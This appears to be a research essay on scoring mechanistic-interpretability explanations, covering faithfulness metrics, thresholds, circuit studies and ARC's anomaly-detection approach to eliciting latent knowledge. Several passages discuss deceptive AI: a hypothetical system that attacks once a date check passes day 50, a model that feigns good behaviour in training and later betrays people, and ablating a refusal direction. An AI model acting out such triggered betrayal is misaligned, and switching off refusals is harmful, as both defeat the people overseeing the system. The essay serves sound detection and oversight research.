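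An accurate average can also hide errors on single inputs. For the top half that is TRUE on 135 settings, multiplying probabilities gives the exact average, 52.7%, without identifying any of those settings. A different set of gates could be TRUE on the same number of settings and have the same average. The full circuit can't illustrate this, because an average of 100% means it is TRUE on every setting.

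A proof is the strictest test of an explanation that covers only part of the structure. If we know only that the last gate is an OR, both halves could still be FALSE on every setting, so the guarantee is 0% even though the best estimate is 75%. The constant explanation also guarantees nothing until someone checks every setting, and those checks produce the lookup table.

None of these scores directly measures whether an explanation also covers other behaviors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this quality co-explanation and list it among those that interpretability methods often neglect. The negation explanation has some of it, since it also predicts that each gate in one half will have the opposite value from its partner in the other half.

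### Choosing a measure for the job

Ablation can test whether certain parts of a network matter for a behavior. To test a claim about what a part computes, researchers need causal scrubbing or interchange interventions. Description length is useful for comparing summaries of the same data, such as sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes.

A compact proof is the right choice when someone needs a guarantee and the network is small enough to allow one. Error against compute is more relevant for estimating how often a model fails, especially if failures are rare. ARC also finds that measure easier to work with than surprise accounting.

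The explanation-based criterion of knowledge requires a measure that rejects both the lookup table and the constant. In this example, total surprise is the only single number that rejects both. A proof also distinguishes the negation explanation from these two, but only if we consider the proof's guarantee and length together.

Another branch of explainability research looks for the inputs behind a particular decision, and there the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are sufficiency, which measures how well the model maintains its output when given only the inputs named in the explanation, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls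 when those inputs are removed.

Suppose a lender's model gives a 90% probability of default for an applicant with missed payments, high debt and low income. The table shows what happens when the explanation names either missed payments or high debt.

| Explanation | Output with only this input | Output without this input |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60% | 90% |
| High debt | 20% | 60% |

Missed payments score better on sufficiency because that input alone keeps the output closer to 90%, but high debt scores better on comprehensiveness because removing missed payments has no effect.

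Shanklin and colleagues think neither criterion has to be wrong, because "faithful" leaves several choices open: what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. Scoring the circuit involved the same choices, and the result was 100% with a shared setting for both halves but as low as 50.1% with separate settings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify these choices. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. The purpose of the notices supported some of the choices in one bank's proposed method for selecting reasons, but did not clearly justify others.

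### Whether the measures agree in practice

ARC's two measures gave similar results on small networks. ARC used both to assess two estimates of the accuracy of the AlgZoo network with 32 weights. The estimates roughly matched sampling, and ARC thought they came close to a full understanding. A region-by-region analysis of much deeper networks would fail on both measures, because it would take too long to compete with sampling and its surprise would far exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC generally considers matching sampling the easier standard, so an explanation could meet it and still fall short of full understanding.

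Faithfulness scores for circuits often contain similar errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods found in pretrained language models. The better circuit in each pair matches the model's answers more often on new prompts. Under resampling, scores based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers.

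Across resampling, mean and zero ablation, all three scores ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The scores come from the same ablated runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be. The mistakes were usually small under resampling, where the circuit ranked higher matched about 1 to 2 percentage points fewer answers on average. The comparison also favors resampling somewhat, because the researchers used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

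To find out why the scores went wrong, the researchers chose 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the model's original activations outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases without changing the circuits. In those cases, the scores had partly measured how well each circuit worked with the replacement activations.

Rankings by size and task loss can be much more misleading. A February 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tests a method by Gao and colleagues that trains transformers with mostly zero weights and then prunes them to find small circuits. The post largely reproduces their finding that these models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones at the same loss. But the pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed about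 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 for similar accuracy.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun refers to the first. In the sentences used for pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits had low loss and few nodes but used this shortcut instead of the model's method. When both names had the same gender, these circuits failed almost completely, whereas the original model was right 81% of the time.

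The post's author switched from mean to zero ablation because zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful. A commenter who works on splitting up weights reported similar problems and explained that, in a large network, a search can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, so that almost any small circuit appears to work. The commenter recommended removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes instead.

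*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar failure in a Boolean toy model whose true computation is known. A cross-layer transcoder rewrites a network using features that can each contribute directly to several later layers. In the toy model, the transcoder could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step circuits. The resulting explanation matched the model's behavior but left out the intermediate steps.

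## Setting a threshold for a good enough explanation

A score can rank explanations, but deciding whether one is good enough requires a threshold. Some researchers set it at a fixed percentage, and others at the score that random parts of the network achieve. Researchers can also fix a target and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. In surprise accounting, the search can stop when total surprise matches the bits of optimization, while ARC's newer standard requires estimates as accurate as sampling. An explanation can also count as good enough if it is useful for some further task.

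### Fixed percentages

*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic, accepts a circuit if it recovers between 99% and 101% of the model's logit difference. The search ranks connections by estimated importance, starts with the top 100 and adds 20 at a time until the score falls in this range. Christiano's 2022 rule for partial explanations similarly sets a required share of 1 − ε.

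A fixed threshold such as 99% is easy to apply but arbitrary. The "John and Mary" circuit, which has 26 attention heads, falls well short of it at 87%. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set no passing score and used further tests to find out what the circuit was missing.

An attribution graph traces one output of a language model back through the features of a transcoder to the words of the prompt, with "error nodes" standing for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains two scores for these graphs that Ameisen and Lindsey introduced in 2025. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt words instead of error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from prompt to output that run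 entirely through features. It is stricter because one error node disqualifies a path. If 90% of the input at every step comes from features and every path has four steps, completeness is 90% but replacement is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

One of Anthropic's example graphs from 2025 had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. People can't read a full graph, so researchers prune it. In another Anthropic graph, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70. The default therefore depends on both how much a person can read and how much of the computation the graph covers.

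### Comparison with random circuits

A percentage is hard to judge without knowing what a random set of parts would score. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) provides this comparison for another "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2. The model's logit difference was 3.55, and it fell to −3.55 when all attention heads received activations from altered sentences. On a scale where these two values are 100% and 0%, the circuit scored 101%, while a hundred random circuits with the same number of heads averaged 22%.

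*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the comparison into a statistical test. To pass, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, with at most a 5% risk that this conclusion is wrong. In 100 comparisons, it has to win at least 96. Winning 90 isn't enough, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% of all random circuits would do at least that well more than half the time.

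All four published circuits tested in trained models did better than random ones. The "John and Mary" circuit even beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. But a random circuit can fail because it lacks a single essential connection, so the test shows that a circuit contains the essential connections without ruling out many useless ones.

Shi and colleagues therefore added three stricter tests. In the first, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. In the second, removing the circuit should leave a model whose performance is unrelated to the original's. In the third, every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

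| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No useless connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "John and Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the "John and Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. The first two tests are also less strict than they seem, because a circuit passes if the data reveal no problem, so testing it on too few examples makes it more likely to pass. They did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass this way.

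### The smallest circuit that reaches a target

Researchers can also fix the score that circuits must reach and compare their sizes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using transformers in which most weights are zero. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, an algorithm removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15 nats, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

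The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The size of any one circuit depends on the target loss of 0.15, but the ratio was roughly the same for other target losses.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a threshold to define circuit size. They took pairs of "John and Mary" prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of a few attention heads from one run into the other. A set of heads passes if this switches the model to the other prompt's answer in more than a given share of pairs, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that passes. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, in GPT-2 small and in five models that differ from one another only in their random starting point.

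At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two each. At 95%, some of those five need two heads and others need three, although all five do the task almost perfectly. In one model, the circuit at 95% grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. When the best pair of heads scores close to 95%, a tiny change in the weights can add a head to the circuit. The number of heads reported for a model therefore depends partly on the threshold.

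### Behavior in the unexplained remainder

Any threshold below 100% allows an explanation to leave something out, and the score doesn't show what. Suppose a coding model adds a security hole to one program in 10,000. An explanation covers only the model's normal work, so the ablated model doesn't add the security hole. The ablated model also differs from the original on 100 of every 10,000 programs for harmless reasons, so the two match 98.99% of the time. If the threshold is 99.5%, researchers can reach it by fixing 60 of the 100 harmless differences without finding the security hole. To find it, they would have to score the affected programs separately, which they can do only if they already suspect something.

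If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough for the right answer, an explanation that finds only one of them can score 100%. To check their own circuit for missing parts like this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then tested whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were random or all had the same role. But when the researchers searched for heads whose removal would make the two differ as much as possible, the gap between their scores reached 87% of the model's original logit difference.

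Part of the reason is that GPT-2 has backup heads. Removing all the heads that normally copy the right name lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues included eight of them in their circuit. A simpler circuit without them was about as faithful, so a threshold on faithfulness alone would have given no reason to look for them.

### Scores on new inputs

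A circuit can also pass on one set of inputs and fail on another. In the earlier example of pronouns in sparse models, circuits with low loss failed almost completely when both names in a sentence had the same gender. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for several versions of the "John and Mary" task. One GPT-2 circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it, −0.41 on a version with filler, −0.62 on one with three people and 0.29 on another version. The circuit scored poorly even on the sentences used to find it, so these figures are weak evidence about circuits that pass a high threshold, but they show how much a score can change when only the wording of the task does.

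The same problem affects sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers usually score on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. With a GPT-2 autoencoder, about 11 of the 20 stayed the same on average, and only about 5 did when another model rephrased the whole sentence. With an autoencoder for the larger Gemma 2 model, about 18 stayed the same after the synonym swap and about 14 after the rephrasing.

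Some of this change may be warranted, because the underlying model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated limits on how far an autoencoder's output can be from the activations it replaces, for any combination of synonyms. Using these limits in training reduced the guaranteed maximum error in one GPT-2 layer by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every such combination.

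### The best of many attempts

Researchers usually test more than one explanation. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a circuit's true score is 89%. On 100 random prompts, it will pass, by getting more than 90 right, about a third of the time. If researchers test ten such circuits, each on its own 100 prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 98%.

He and colleagues measured this effect in the six GPT-2 models. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true score of the best set of heads, so that every set should fail. When they tested all the sets on the same 100 prompts, at least one passed 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 16% of the time.

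Their remedy works like a series of bets. The researchers give each proposed circuit a share of an initial stake, which they bet on the circuit's success with every new prompt. They set the odds so that bets on a circuit below the threshold aren't expected to make money. They accept the claim that some circuit passes only if the total reaches 20 times the initial stake. If every circuit is below the threshold, this happens at most 5% of the time, no matter how long the betting lasts. A search may keep proposing new circuits, provided that the bets on each one use only prompts drawn after it was proposed. In 3,600 trials on false claims about the GPT-2 models, the method accepted none.

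The number of prompts needed to confirm that a circuit passes a threshold grows with the inverse square of the distance between its true score and the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, confirming a circuit whose true score is 91% takes roughly 16 times as many prompts as confirming one at 94%. He and colleagues also tested seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims in advance, each stating that some set of at most a certain number of heads passes a given threshold. They confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Showing that no smaller circuit passes takes more interventions, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

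This procedure protects against lucky samples but not against a search that exploits flaws in the score. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, warns that a circuit can be highly faithful only because the search rewarded faithfulness. It recommends checking that the circuit contains parts people had already identified, that removing it destroys the behavior, and that a random circuit of the same size performs poorly.

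Testing on more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix a flawed score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* checked whether circuits with higher scores also matched the model better on new inputs. In one group of automatically found circuits, scores based on resampling ranked 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order. With mean ablation, 46.2% of pairs were in the wrong order, so choosing the circuit with the higher score was hardly better than choosing at random.

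Researchers can also search over settings, and one who can choose the score after seeing the results has a good chance of passing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, varying settings such as the search method, ablation, score and threshold. The passing mark was relative to each score. With comprehensiveness as the score, 99.7% of the combinations produced a circuit that passed, compared with only 22% for sufficiency.

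### When several explanations pass

Raising the threshold doesn't help if two different explanations both score 100%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A always gives the right output when B is set to 0, and a circuit with only B does the same when A is set to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct explanation, which includes both nodes, and leaves a tie between the two one-node circuits.

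Intervening on single nodes distinguishes the tied circuits. If the input is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under every such intervention. A different test can therefore separate tied explanations when a stricter threshold on the original test cannot.

Ties like this are common in small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) concludes from its experiments that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation and that simplicity can't single one out either. It asks whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

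Performance on a task is even weaker evidence of the method behind it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Four of them sort the list and two look for duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate, so a threshold on accuracy would not distinguish the algorithms. Comparing the networks' internal activations did, and it also showed that the sorting algorithms resembled each other.

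Lin and Liu followed their audit of unstated assumptions with a larger one, in which two people coded 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no sections on assumptions, though the full texts might have contained some. Setting a threshold assumes that no rival explanation would also pass it, and a high score doesn't support that assumption.

### Choosing the threshold by its use

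If no score is right for every purpose, the threshold could depend on the purpose. An explanation would then be good enough if people could use it for what they intend.

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict when GPT-2 would fail. The circuit detects which name appears twice, so they predicted that GPT-2 would choose the wrong name more often if the other name was repeated too. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence instead repeated John, the name that already appeared twice, the share was 0.4%. An explanation that recovers 87% of the logit difference was good enough for this purpose, despite its gaps.

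Gao and colleagues also made a successful prediction from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so in a very long list the average should become too weak for the model to detect that the list is nested. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the prediction concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

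A purpose can also call for a stricter threshold. Mahale considers whether a company could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts should then reach the same conclusion, so he requires at least 80% of the reasonable combinations of settings to produce the most common conclusion. In his study, 41% produced it, attributing the behavior mainly to early layers, while the second most common conclusion attributed it to late layers. Among circuits of equal size, those found by a search disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random ones, so circuits can be better than chance and still be unsuitable for an official document. The study covers only one model and one task.

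One objection is that success at a task may depend little on the explanation. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found their confusing sentences without the circuit. An intervention can also work when nobody understands much about the mechanism. Tests by He and colleagues confirmed that removing a single direction from the activations of five chat models reduces their refusal rates on harmful requests, from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. This is enough for someone who wants to switch refusals off, but it doesn't explain how the models recognize a harmful request.

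A threshold tied to one use also makes explanations harder to reuse. Someone who reads that a circuit passed may rely on it for a purpose that nobody tested. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines so that outsiders can tell which findings to trust, but it proposes only minimal requirements that can be revised, because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

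The most serious objection is that setting a threshold requires being able to check whether the model got the right answer. Wang and colleagues could see whether GPT-2 chose the wrong name, and Gao and colleagues could count brackets. But the owner of the SmartVault would use an explanation to find out whether the diamond is still there when the cameras can't show it. Practice cases with known answers can rule out bad explanations, but an explanation could pass all of them and still fail in the cases where the owner needs it.

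## Whether a threshold can decide what a model knows

Under the explanation-based criterion, a model knows a fact if a good enough explanation of its predictions has to use that fact. We can check this with a score and a threshold by leaving the fact out and seeing whether the explanation still passes. If a fact matters on almost every input, most measures will show that an explanation needs it. They are less reliable for rare facts, and the fact that a camera has been tampered with is likely to be rare.

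### A fact that matters once in a million inputs

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has to take tampering into account on one input in a million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On that input, leaving the tampering out of the explanation raises the loss by 10 units. The baseline loss is 5 units above the predictor's own loss. Averaged over all inputs, the omission costs 0.00001 units, so the share of the loss recovered is

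$$1 - \frac{10 / 1{,}000{,}000}{5} = 99.9998\%$$

The explanation would pass a threshold of 99% or even 99.999%, and the criterion would then imply that the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. Researchers would probably miss the tiny drop in the score, since a test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of including a tampered one. Causal scrubbing has the same problem because it also averages the loss over inputs. A compact proof can count every tampered input as an error and still guarantee an accuracy of up to 99.9999%.

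Description length and surprise accounting compare what it costs to state a fact with what the fact saves. If adding a fact takes $k$ bits and saves $s$ bits on a share $q$ of $n$ inputs, it lowers the total only if

$$nqs > k$$

With $k = 40$, $s = 10$ and $q$ equal to one in a million, $n$ has to exceed 4 million. So the predictor knows about the tampering if we count 5 million predictions, but not if we count 3 million. We could set $n$ to the number of training examples, since those were the predictor's only chances to learn the fact. But then two networks with identical weights could know different things because one had trained on more data, and a mechanistic explanation is supposed to leave out training history.

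Under ARC's newer standard, an explanation has to make estimates as accurate as sampling. Leaving out the tampering makes an estimate of the average loss wrong by 0.00001 units. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 unit, sampling needs 10 billion runs to get its typical error that low, so the explanation can omit the tampering on any smaller budget. If the explanation has to estimate the loss for each scene instead, omitting the tampering makes it wrong by 10 units for one scene in a million, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0001. Sampling reaches that error with 10,000 runs per scene if the loss also has a standard deviation of 1 unit within each scene. The explanation therefore has to include the tampering at a budget a million times smaller, because squaring errors before averaging them gives large, rare errors more weight.

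Researchers could make the fact matter by choosing different inputs. If the set contains only tampered videos, including the fact improves the explanation's score from the fifth video on. But they would have to know which videos were tampered with. In a comment on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Hilton suggests first finding the best explanation of a model's average loss, then fine-tuning that explanation to focus on the inputs relevant to a particular rare failure. Someone still has to specify the failure, and the owner of the SmartVault can't recognize tampering from the videos.

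A fact can also be essential to an explanation even if it has never changed an output. Mark Xu of ARC gave an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. An AI system checks the date every time it runs and is set to attack people from day 50 onward. Its developers train it only up to day 40, so it never attacks. An explanation of its good behavior has to mention that the check always gave the same result, because nothing else prevents an attack. If the check could as easily have gone the other way on each of 1,000 runs, leaving out the results would add 1,000 bits of surprise. By the criterion, the system knows that it is not yet day 50.

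On day 50 the check gives a new result and the explanation no longer applies, so a detector could raise an alarm before the attack. Xu admits that the detector would also raise false alarms. If every date in training was before 2024, for example, a harmless system's first run in 2024 would look just as suspicious.

### Christiano's rule for partial explanations

In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano uses a threshold to decide whether a new prediction might have come about for an abnormal reason. The rule starts from an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera in trusted footage. In the simplest case, the explanation lists separate reasons that account for shares $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of the cases. Researchers don't know which reasons are bad. But if they chose the footage carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together account for no more than a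 small share $\varepsilon$. Any set $S$ of reasons that covers the rest could then be the complete set of good ones:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

For a new video, the rule uses the set that explains the prediction least well among all those that meet this condition. The prediction counts as suspect if that set fails to explain it.

The table gives an example with four invented reasons. When $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as a reason's share, the rule can leave that reason out and so flag predictions that depend on it.

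| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted footage | Flagged if ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Staff enter and leave the diamond alone | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| A thief tries to take it and fails | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 up to just under 0.005 flag the tampering without also flagging the failed theft. Researchers who set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 to be safe would flag both, and researchers who chose 0.0005 because they overestimated the quality of their footage would flag neither. If failed thefts were rarer than tampering, no value would flag the tampering alone.

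The rule and the criterion of knowledge need different thresholds. At $\varepsilon = 0.002$, an explanation of the trusted footage can pass without including tampering, so the rule can flag tampered videos. But by the criterion, the same omission means that the predictor doesn't know about tampering. An explanation has to include tampering only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001, and then the rule accepts tampered videos as normal.

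The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides its reasons. Suppose someone splits "nobody enters the vault" into 1,000 equally common cases according to the lighting and the time of day. Each case has a share of 0.0007, so at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ the rule can leave out any one of them, and it therefore flags them all. Christiano warns that choosing reasons must be like picking terms from a sum, and that the rule fails if a search can single out individual cases.

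He also describes a case where the reasons are that numerous. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the diamond's stable appearance depends on a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, the tendency of things to stay where they are. The rule then can't distinguish any one kind from tampering. If each prediction depends on a single kind, the rule flags every ordinary video, though with a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$ it would flag none of them. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. Researchers could lower $\varepsilon$, which requires cleaner footage, or have the AI propose plans that rely on the normal mix of reasons.

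Xu is similarly optimistic about new inputs from the same source as the trusted ones. If a system never misbehaves in a million trusted runs, its rate of misbehavior is probably not much above one in a million. He expects about the same rate of false alarms from a detector that flags every mechanism absent from those runs. But this assumes that the system uses few mechanisms. With a billion equally common ones, a million runs would include at most 0.1% of them, and the detector would flag at least 99.9% of new inputs. Xu hopes that real mechanisms are more general. For example, a system that uses the same algorithm to add larger numbers than before is not using a new mechanism.

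Christiano is more worried about good outcomes that come about in a new way. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted footage, the AI's first clever defense against a thief would look as abnormal as tampering. He suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops the thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, whereas tampering with both sensors would make them agree for a different reason.

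The revised rule picks the set of reasons that explains each sensor's reading on the new input but otherwise explains as little as possible about why the readings agree. For the clever defense, the set has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, which also explains the agreement. For tampering, the set can include the interference with each sensor but leave out the connection between them, so the agreement remains unexplained and the rule flags the tampering. The set must still cover $1 - \varepsilon$ of the trusted footage, so the revised rule also needs a cutoff.

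David Matolcsi doubts that a suitable threshold exists. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second of his 2025 posts on ARC's plans, he imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that fights them off with a swarm of its own. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to include this defense might also include tampering. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a thief used an unfamiliar type of drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them.

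A broad definition could also miss a betrayal. A model that behaves well in training to gain power, and later turns on people to gain power, arguably acts for the same reason both times. Christiano had hoped to separate the two cases by looking at what makes the model's answers vary. In training, the model has settled on honesty and its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while in a betrayal they vary with its strategy. Matolcsi never understood why ARC was confident that a distinction between these cases must exist. Without a working algorithm, neither view is easy to test.

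### Replies in defense of the criterion

If knowledge came in degrees, the criterion would no longer need a cutoff. We could report how far an explanation's score falls when we remove the fact, rather than whether the explanation passes. Tampering would then account for 0.0002% of the loss recovered in the first example, and no small change in the model could switch it from knowing a fact to not knowing it. But the drop in score combines how often a fact matters with how much the model relies on it when it does. A predictor could model every tampered scene in perfect detail and still get 0.0002%. Someone who has to approve or reject a plan would also still need a cutoff.

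We could instead say that a model knows a fact relative to a behavior. The predictor would then know about tampering relative to its predictions for tampered scenes, but not relative to its predictions as a whole. If the gap between baseline and model is 5 units on tampered scenes too, an explanation that omits tampering recovers −100% of the loss there. This also removes the conflict with Christiano's rule, because explanations of the trusted footage can omit tampering while an explanation of the new video can't.

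The drawback is that "does the model know about tampering?" has no answer until someone chooses the inputs. On a single new prediction, which is the natural choice, the fact would fail surprise accounting because stating it takes 40 bits and saves only 10. Christiano's rule avoids this by finding the explanation on a large set of inputs and using the new input only to check whether the explanation still applies.

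If we define a model's knowledge relative to a behavior, we can also leave out things that most people would say it knows. Christiano suggests testing detectors on a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the right answer, or it may expect the character not to know it. In the second case, an explanation has to include the character's ignorance, but it may not need the right answer if the model simply picks a common misconception. We would have to look at another behavior, such as the model's answer to a direct question, to find out that it knows the right answer.

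A stricter reading of "has to use" counts only the facts that every passing explanation uses. Nobody could then make a fact count as knowledge by adding it to an explanation that worked without it. But models often have more than one way to reach an answer. Suppose a plan contains two signs of tampering, a command that cuts a cable and one that edits the access log, and the predictor needs only one of them. One explanation can pass with the cable alone and another with the log alone, so the predictor counts as knowing about neither. If it infers from each sign that someone has tampered with the camera, both explanations use that conclusion, so the conclusion still counts as knowledge. If it goes straight from each sign to the doctored picture, it counts as knowing nothing about the tampering. Confirming that every passing explanation uses a fact also requires showing that no explanation passes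 without it, which takes a great many interventions even for pairs of attention heads.

These replies all assume that someone can tell which facts an explanation uses. ARC's explanations may be too complicated for people to read, and a fact about a diamond won't be labeled as one. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes a way around this, which is to detect when an abnormal mechanism produced the model's report. Such a detector can raise an alarm without describing the cause, but people can't learn from the alarm what the model knows. Even if people could read the explanation, a model can represent a claim without believing it. *Two challenges for ELK* treats this distinction as a separate difficulty for ARC's project.

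ARC's current plan is to explain all the structure that training creates, which would avoid having to decide which facts are important enough. The explanation would include a rare fact as long as the network had learned it. But it would then include tampering if the network had learned about it, even if no prediction depended on it. We would still need a test like ablation to separate the facts the model uses from those it only stores. The plan also still limits the explanation's length and the time for making estimates, and either limit could exclude a rare fact. So far, ARC has come close to explaining everything only in tiny networks.

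### Tests on models with hidden knowledge

In a 2022 post, Christiano proposed several experiments in which a model gives the same output for two different reasons. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. In training, two distant sensors fire exactly 200 steps apart because a small moving pattern called a glider passes one and then the other. The task is to recognize a new case in which two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing.

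Most experiments since then have used language models in which researchers planted a secret. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. In addition problems, for example, the models with "Bob" in the prompt accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

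Mallen and Belrose then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%. The best type of probe averaged 72% at picking out true answers, compared with 59% for the models' own answers as Bob and 80% for their answers as Alice. The activations therefore still contained much of the correct information when the models gave Bob's answers.

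Mallen and Belrose also built an anomaly detector, which measures how far the probes' outputs on a question are from their usual values on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 94%. They chose AUROC partly because it doesn't require a threshold, but they note that anyone who uses the detector will need one. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of Alice's questions flags only about 45% of Bob's. If Bob appeared on one question in a million, that threshold would produce roughly 20,000 false alarms for each of Bob's questions it flagged.

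Some of the 94% may have come from the names, since a detector can do well just by flagging inputs without "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character and tested detectors on held-out names. In a comparison on one model, detection improved only on modular addition and stayed the same or got worse on the other tasks. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best detector's AUROC for four of the tasks.

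| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Squaring | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

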